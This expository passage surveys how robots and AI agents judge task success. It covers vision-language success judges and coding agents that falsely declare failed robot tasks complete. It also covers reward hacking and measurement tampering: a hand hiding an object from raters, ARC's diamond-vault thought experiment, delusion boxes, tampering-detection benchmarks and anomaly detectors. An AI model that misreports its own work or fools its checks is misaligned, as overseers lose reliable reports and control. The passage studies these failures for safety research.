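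*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated T-shirt-folding task, an error of 2 centimetres covers only about eight pixels of the camera image. Each pixel then covers about 2.5 millimetres, so at that scale a peg that stopped 2 millimetres short would be out of place by less than one pixel.

Navasardyan and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked through the errors by hand. The judges usually noticed when a robot had picked up the wrong object, but usually missed it when a gripper had closed on nothing or a grasp had slipped. This is an impression from a small share of the errors, since nobody has sorted the whole collection by type of failure. In some cases the judge also seemed to assess the approach rather than the result. It counted a bolt as inserted once the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway, in effect replacing the predicate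 "the bolt is in" with "the bolt reached the hole". Four of the sources include recordings of force or sound, which might have settled such cases, but the judges got only pictures and the instruction.

Cropping the picture to the part of the scene that mattered made the judge slightly more accurate. A model that didn't know the outcome used four frames and the instruction to draw a rectangle around that part, and the judge saw only what was inside it. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, was on simulated scenes where the important object was small, but scores fell on three of the 13 sources. In tests with Gemma as the judge, blacking out the rest of the picture worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped part gave a smaller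 gain. This suggests that cropping helps by removing distractions.

### What a verdict of success is worth

How far a laboratory can trust a judge's "success" verdict depends on how often the robot succeeds, as well as on the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time, on successes and failures alike, and the robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 succeed, and the judge correctly labels 154 of them as successes. The other 800 fail, and the judge wrongly labels 23% of them, or 184, as successes. Only 154 of its 338 success verdicts, or 46%, are right.

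If a laboratory used this judge to select training examples, more than half of the examples would be failures. A robot that stopped at the first "success" verdict would more often than not stop without having completed its task. The judge's "failure" verdicts would be more reliable, with 616 of 662 (93%) correct. If the robot succeeded in 80% of its attempts, the figures would be reversed, and 93% of the "success" verdicts would be correct.

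The result also depends on whether the judge errs towards success or failure. Navasardyan and colleagues report a systematic bias towards success when the evidence is ambiguous, based on the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model whose reasoning they could read. In one case the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another, the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Wrong answers also came with longer reasoning than right ones, 1,868 characters on average against 1,464, so the errors don't come from too little reasoning. But Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, followed no fixed procedure, and state that none of these observations is statistically supported.

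Their other figures suggest that models lean in different directions. RoboFAC-7B answers "failure" to almost everything, so nearly all of its errors are rejected successes. Gemini 3 Flash shares few errors with it (an overlap of 0.11, where 1 would mean identical errors) and Gemma shares more (0.28). These overlaps roughly imply that Gemini passes about 37% of failures and rejects 15% of successes, while Gemma passes only 14% of failures and rejects 34% of successes. On this estimate, Gemma errs towards failure overall, even though the examples from its reasoning err towards success. In the source that contains only failures, Gemini passed 18 of the 30 episodes and Gemma passed eight, which fits this pattern. If a robot succeeds in 20% of 1,000 attempts, the three kinds of judge would perform as follows.

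| Judge | Successes passed, of 200 | Failures passed, of 800 | "Success" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right 77% of the time on both | 154 | 184 | 46% |
| leans towards success, like the estimate for Gemini | 170 | 296 | 36% |
| leans towards failure, like the estimate for Gemma | 132 | 112 | 54% |

So a bias towards success makes the problem worse, because when failures are common, accepting a few more of them as successes does more damage than rejecting a few more real successes.

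Errors also distort comparisons between robots. The 77% judge would measure a success rate of 20% as 34% and a rate of 40% as 45%, so a control program that had doubled its success rate would seem to have improved by only a third. A laboratory that knew the judge's error rates could correct for this by subtracting 0.23 from the measured rate and dividing the result by 0.54. But the error rates vary between sources, so the laboratory would have to measure them on its own recordings.

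Accuracy alone can hide all of this, as it did for DeepSeek-VL2 in ViPlan. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that, on a balanced sample from the same source, the model recognised all 30 failures but only two of the 30 successes.

### Agents that judge their own work

An agent that controls a robot also has to decide when to stop. Bai and colleagues tested this with two coding agents that send commands to a robot arm, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The 30 simulated tasks included the Tower of Hanoi, setting up a row of dominoes and fitting a graphics card. The main aim was to compare 13 sets of commands, from single joint movements to whole operations such as "pick" and "place". An episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up, or ran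 out of turns or time. A separate program determined the true outcome from the simulator's records without telling the agent.

The table covers one attempt at each task with each set of commands. The counts of episodes follow from the published percentages.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 390 | 390 |
| Failed episodes | 117 | 110 |
| Failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion | 96 (82.1%) | 78 (70.9%) |
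| Claims of completion that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |

About three in four of the agents' claims to have finished a task were true, mainly because the agents completed about 70% of the tasks. They claimed success on nearly every task they completed, but also on most of the tasks they failed. Their balanced accuracy in judging their own work was about 0.59 and 0.65.

An agent can miss a failure because its pictures don't show it, or because it doesn't use what they show. To separate these cases, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, in a new session, the instruction and the last pictures the agent had received before claiming to have finished. They left out six tasks whose outcome hardly shows in a final picture, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, and one that neither agent had solved. On the remaining 23 tasks, the judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.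 It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's, so it wasn't simply strict.

Most of the false claims therefore happened because the agent did not use the evidence available to it, at least on tasks whose outcome the camera can show. Codex was running the same model as the judge. In one episode it reported setting up four dominoes in a chain, added that "one blue domino fell during handling", and still declared the task complete. The fresh judge pointed out that the fallen domino broke the chain.

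It is less clear why the same model does better in a new session. The fresh judge had no record of the plan or earlier commands and had only one question to answer, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. A long record of commands may lead an agent to assume that they worked, as Shakey's software did with the blocked doorway. Codex made 92% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code made 70% of its own that way. However, the software gave both agents new pictures after every reply that moved an arm, so they usually had a recent view.

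If the fresh judge had checked every claim as accurately as it judged the 23 tasks, the share of false claims would have fallen from 26% to about 10% for Claude Code and from 22% to about 5% for Codex. Such a check needs only one more request to a model, but it does not help with tasks where the evidence is missing, which is common in ordinary recordings. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) reports that a person who labelled 200 public robot videos could not clearly classify 65 of them as success or failure.

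### Why checking each action helped little

Bai and colleagues also tried automatic checks after each grasp and placement, using the robot's own readings and cameras. These checks agreed with human labels for 97% of grasps and 80% of placements, but they barely changed how often the robot claimed to have finished a task it had failed. ViPlan's software checks the effects of each action in a similar way.

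| | Episodes | Failed | Failed and claimed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported to the agent | 60 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 60 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The counts behind the percentages go from 14 to 13 to 15, although the percentages seem to improve steadily. Retrying failed actions lowered the percentage only because more episodes failed. Only two of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp.

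A task can fail even when every action in it succeeds. Suppose a robot places five dominoes and each one stands upright where the robot put it, so every placement passes its check. The chain still won't fall if one gap is longer than a domino is tall. Checking each placement separately misses this because the goal depends on the dominoes' positions relative to each other. On a real robot, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing and wrongly declared the task complete.

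### Robot policies that carry on without the object

Some robots, such as those controlled by a vision-language-action model, have no separate goal test. This kind of model is a neural network that turns camera pictures, an instruction and the robot's own joint and gripper readings directly into movements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, treat such a robot as having declared its task complete when its movements stop changing much, and judge from the pictures whether the goal is met.

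Researchers suspected that these models rely too heavily on the body readings. To test this, they gave a real robot arm the task of picking up a cup and putting it in a box, then closed the gripper too early, near the cup but not around it. The readings then resembled those of a successful grasp, although the cup was plainly visible outside the gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the box without the cup, in effect treating the closed gripper as a sign that it held the cup.

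When Li and colleagues replaced the body readings with zeros, the robot carried on in only 17 of 50 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. But its success rate in normal use fell from 70% to 40%, so the readings also contain information that the robot needs. They therefore kept the readings and added a vision-language model that describes the current stage of the task, for instance that the cheese is no longer in the gripper. The system uses an internal representation of this description to strengthen the visual signals in the network.

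They tested it on eight simulated tasks in which objects drop, swap places or start somewhere new. Success rose from 36% with the original model, π0, to 59% with a small observer and 62% with a large one. On a real robot, success across five tests of ten trials each rose from 62% to 88%, with the largest gains when an object was dropped. These success rates measure false completions only indirectly, but they show that a robot recovers more often when something prompts it to use the pictures it already has.

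### Why judges do better on familiar robots

Some developers report much better results than those of Navasardyan and colleagues. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, built their judge from a general model, InternVL3-8B, and more than 36,000 examples balanced between successes and failures. They made the failures automatically from successful demonstrations. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open. For recordings of real robots, they changed the instruction or replaced the final picture with the first one so that nothing appeared to have happened. Guardian compares pictures from before and after each step, and when it detects a failure, the robot repeats the step or makes a new plan. Pacaud and colleagues report that this raised task success in simulation and on a real robot.

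A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to help in this way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot succeeds half of the time and may try once more if the judge reports a failure. The judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the robot's success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%. The gain can disappear if a failed attempt makes the next one harder, for example by leaving the cup on the floor.

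Guardian's accuracy is still much lower on other laboratories' recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues used 13 sources, two of them from Guardian's own developers. Guardian did far better than InternVL3-8B on those two and worse on the other 11. All five specialised judges had lower average scores than the general models they were built from, though Guardian's was only 0.002 lower.

RoboJev estimates the probability that a robot has succeeded from ten frames of the main camera's video and the last frame from any other cameras. Chen trained it on 52,598 episodes, including some recorded with an inexpensive robot arm called the SO-101. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new SO-101 episodes and 78.2% on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training data.

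| Balanced accuracy | Familiar recordings | Recordings from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 80% | 60% |
| General model it started from | 57% | 64% |
| RoboJev | 95% | 78% |
| Model it started from | 88% | 79% |

In both cases, training on robot failures improved the judge on recordings like those it had learned from, but not on others. A camera position, a type of gripper or a way of producing failures can help a judge reach the correct verdict in one laboratory and be useless in another. This explains most of the apparent conflict between the reports, because judges perform well when tested on familiar recordings but only moderately well on recordings collected from 14 places.

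RoboJev's 17-point drop can't all come from poor transfer, because the episodes also differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which have no special training on the SO-101, scored 93.3% and 91.9% on its episodes but 77.8% and 73.9% on those from elsewhere, although Chen gave them only four frames. These newer models' scores also give no sign that the 0.77 found by Navasardyan and colleagues is just a result of testing older models.

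RoboJev's 95.2% may be somewhat high because Chen, its sole author, looked at the test sets during development. The SO-101 test also shares its physical setting with some of the training episodes. RoboJev scored 92.5% on the 80 test episodes from two tasks that were not in its robot training, compared with 91.3% for the model it started from and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

RoboJev's probabilities transfer to unfamiliar robots less well than its verdicts do. The average gap between its stated probability and the actual success rate was 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on the unfamiliar robots, where the stated probability was often too low. If a robot stops when RoboJev's probability of success exceeds 95%, as the PR2 did with its own estimates, the same threshold will correspond to a different actual success rate in each laboratory. Chen recommends choosing the threshold from labelled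 recordings of the robot that will use it.

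## Agents that can change the evidence by which their goal is judged

In the examples so far, goal tests have gone wrong by accident, as when a jolted leg or a reflection made the test come out true. But if a robot is rewarded when the test comes out true, or a planner searches for actions that make it come out true, the system may fool the test instead of achieving the goal.

### A robot hand in front of the object

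In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without writing a reward function. A person saw two short clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the one closer to the goal. The software fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to earn that reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

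Another robot that had to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI's researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth.

A robot can learn a behaviour that misleads its judges without intending to deceive them. In an invented example, a real grasp works in 60% of attempts, while holding the hand in front of the object looks like a grasp in 95%. People who judge from that one camera will approve the second behaviour more often, so it earns more reward and training makes it more common. A judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy after training. A judge that misjudges only one kind of failure in fifty will do well on a test of untrained robots, but training can make nearly every attempt a failure of that kind.

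The white lines worked because someone had noticed the trick.

### A diamond in a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered tricks that nobody can notice. They imagined a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates a large array of equipment to protect a diamond. A trained predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the best rating.

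The goal is to keep the diamond in the vault, but the test is whether the diamond still appears to be there in the video. A plan that stops a thief and a plan that replaces the diamond with a good fake can produce the same video and so get the same rating. People can't tell the two plans apart by reading the actions either, because many action sequences are too complicated to follow.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. They want a method that would work even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. A second sensor helps against accidental errors, but a search for plans that satisfy both sensors can find the rare situations in which both fail.

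Christiano and colleagues propose to use the predictor's own information. If tampering will make the camera show a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image, its internal calculation must account for the tampering somewhere. They want to train an additional output, the reporter, to draw on that calculation and truthfully answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could then reject a plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

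The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but two quite different reporters would answer correctly on all of these scenes. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms to report where the diamond is. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Human label |
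|---|---|---|---|
| diamond in place | yes | yes | yes |
| pedestal visibly empty | no | no | no |
| clumsy tampering that people notice | no | no | no |
| tampering that nobody would notice | no | yes | unreliable |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where there are no reliable labels. If people make mistakes in the other rows, the human simulator will copy those mistakes and fit the training data better than the truthful reporter. The networks that swapped red lights and pedestrians posed a similar problem, but in that case a person could look at the pictures and label the predicates.

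Christiano and colleagues tried to find better sources of labels, and looked for a counterexample to each.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts would still get these cases right, because a human thought of each trick. It would fail on a trick that exploits physics people don't know about.

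AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor.

People could also adopt the most accurate predictive model that training can find. In the worst case, no part of that model would correspond to a diamond, so they could use it to predict the video but not to tell whether the diamond was there.

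These counterexamples show possible failures, and Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the failures will happen. They reject a method if they find a plausible case in which it fails. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Someone who thinks direct translation is easier for a network to learn could accept the argument and still expect simple training to work in most cases.

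### Agents that can alter their own observations

Ten years earlier, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by Ring and Orseau had examined the same difficulty in a more abstract setting. It gave idealised agents a "delusion box", a program the agent writes to change its observations before it receives them. If the environment sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is a function the agent chooses.

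Suppose an agent's goal counts as achieved when its observations pass a given test, and the value of achieving it halves with every step of delay. The agent thinks there may be a box that would let it fake its observations. Faking the right observations would take one step, and really achieving the goal would take ten. If the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, while doing the task is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or one in 512, even if it considers the box very unlikely to exist.

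An agent that maximises a reward signal also uses the box, but it has to be more certain first. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it switches to the box by the time P reaches two thirds. Of the four kinds of agent Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge of its surroundings would avoid using the box constantly.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard replied that a goal need not be a test of observations. He proposed that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then score outcomes by the states of that model. In his first example, three yes-or-no variables follow a repeating pattern, which is randomly disturbed in 1% of steps. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can overwrite its observations, but then it loses the information it needs for guessing. After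 70 steps without that information, there is about a 50% chance that the pattern has been disturbed. The agent therefore leaves its observations alone.

Hibbard acknowledged that he had given examples instead of a proof for a broad class of agents. He also noted that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe.

The reply depends on the agent's model being right. Hibbard (2013) accepts this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, giving the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves in the head. He argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than self-delusion. But a wrong model can also lead back to self-delusion. Suppose a robot scores outcomes by whether the cup is on the shelf in its model, and the model represents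 the detector as reliable and leaves out reflections. The robot finds that whenever it turns a lamp towards the shelf, the detector reports a cup. The best explanation available in its model is that turning the lamp puts a cup on the shelf, so it turns the lamp and stops.

This robot fools itself even though it has no reason to. Hibbard's design removes the motive for tampering that the agent recognises as tampering, but the robot can't recognise tampering that its model leaves out. The PR2's 5% limit on false stops also depends on what its model includes.

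*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a related design, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs. The paper aims to prevent cases like that of a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a satellite navigation bug, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. It concludes that rewarding beliefs solves this only if the reward function can correctly infer from those beliefs whether the task is complete. This is difficult because a learned model encodes its beliefs in an arbitrary way. One model might record 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second.

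Further training could cause such a switch. An agent that considers how its later self will choose may therefore have a reason to keep its model unchanged, which would also preserve the model's errors. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that lacks this reason because it plans as if its current model will stay in use. In either variant, the reward function has to detect "the car has arrived" from a learned internal state, much as ARC's reporter has to detect "the diamond is there".

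### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers can test on small models whether an internal state reveals tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a Diamond object, which is then changed by lines of code written for a "robber" and a "protector". Three measurements then record the greatest shine of anything in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the list's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has replaced the functions that report shine and description.

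The training data contain 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 in which it may occur. Of the 20,000, 40% pass all three measurements with the diamond present and 10% pass them with the diamond gone, so one in five of these passes is fake. A small language model learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to use the model's internal state to compute a score that separates real passes from fake ones, without using the true answers. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real pass scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

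One method uses programs whose measurements disagree, since a mixed result suggests that something like tampering has partly succeeded. The researchers train a classifier to recognize these programs from the model's internal state, then apply it to programs that pass every measurement. The method needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, which two of the group's four datasets lack.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these methods did not come close to the performance of a classifier trained on the true answers, and in another that they did. The other datasets were harder. On stories about an AI that has a profit target and may deceive its auditors, the method based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect. On a set of programming problems, where a function can pass its tests and still be wrong, the simple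 baselines did better than the new methods.

The Alignment Research Center later worked on the same distinction under the name mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to separate cases in which a model predicts that the diamond will really remain from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Such a detector learns what the model's internal activity normally looks like and flags departures, even if the method of tampering was not known in advance.

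Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the output was wrong. This gives some support to ARC's hope that a model's knowledge can be read from its internal state.

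Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted these datasets to test whether detectors could flag the faulty reasoning. They trained the detectors on easy questions that the model answered normally and tested them on harder ones. With only one name for each kind of behaviour, a detector could succeed by recognising the name, so they used 16 names for each. Detection then became much worse on many of the tasks.

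The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores of normal and faulty cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal cases would catch about 69% of faulty ones on Mistral and 31% on Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks. These detectors had seen unlabelled examples from the test questions, as a laboratory might after bad behaviour has appeared. Detectors without such examples, which would have to catch the first case, did modestly worse. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

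Neither experiment trained a model to escape detection. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering code themselves, and Johnston and colleagues trained their models to follow fixed faulty rules. If a laboratory rewarded a system for passing the detector, training would select for fooling the detector, just as it can select for fooling a camera.

### Proving a system safe against a specification

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed proving that a system meets a specification before it acts. Their framework has a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the vault, the specification could be that the diamond stays inside. Covering the lens with a picture of the diamond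 would not help meet this specification, because it refers to the diamond rather than the video. This is an advantage over a planner that searches for good-looking videos.

Smith argued that earlier proofs of correctness applied only to the model, and the same is true of this guarantee. Someone still has to connect "diamond" in the specification with the stone on the pedestal. In the Python vault this is trivial, because the diamond is safe exactly when the list contains a Diamond object. Engineers who write a world model of a building by hand can include a variable for the diamond, but they may leave out whatever trick a capable system would use. A learned model may include more of these tricks but have no variable for the diamond.

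Hibbard encountered this difficulty in 2011. His agents start with a description of what to value, such as a particular person's health, and must match it to some structure in the model they learn. He acknowledged that the description might match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. But he expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work. ARC's worst case, in which the best model contains no familiar objects, directly challenges that expectation.

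A wrong match would be worse than none, because the verifier would not detect it. If "diamond" were matched to "whatever the cameras register as a diamond", the verifier could correctly certify a plan that swaps in a fake. A planner that picks the easiest certified plan might even choose the swap, since thieves would try less hard to steal a glass fake. The approach is therefore more reliable where engineers can define the predicate exactly, as they can for the contents of a Python list, than for conditions such as "nobody is harmed".
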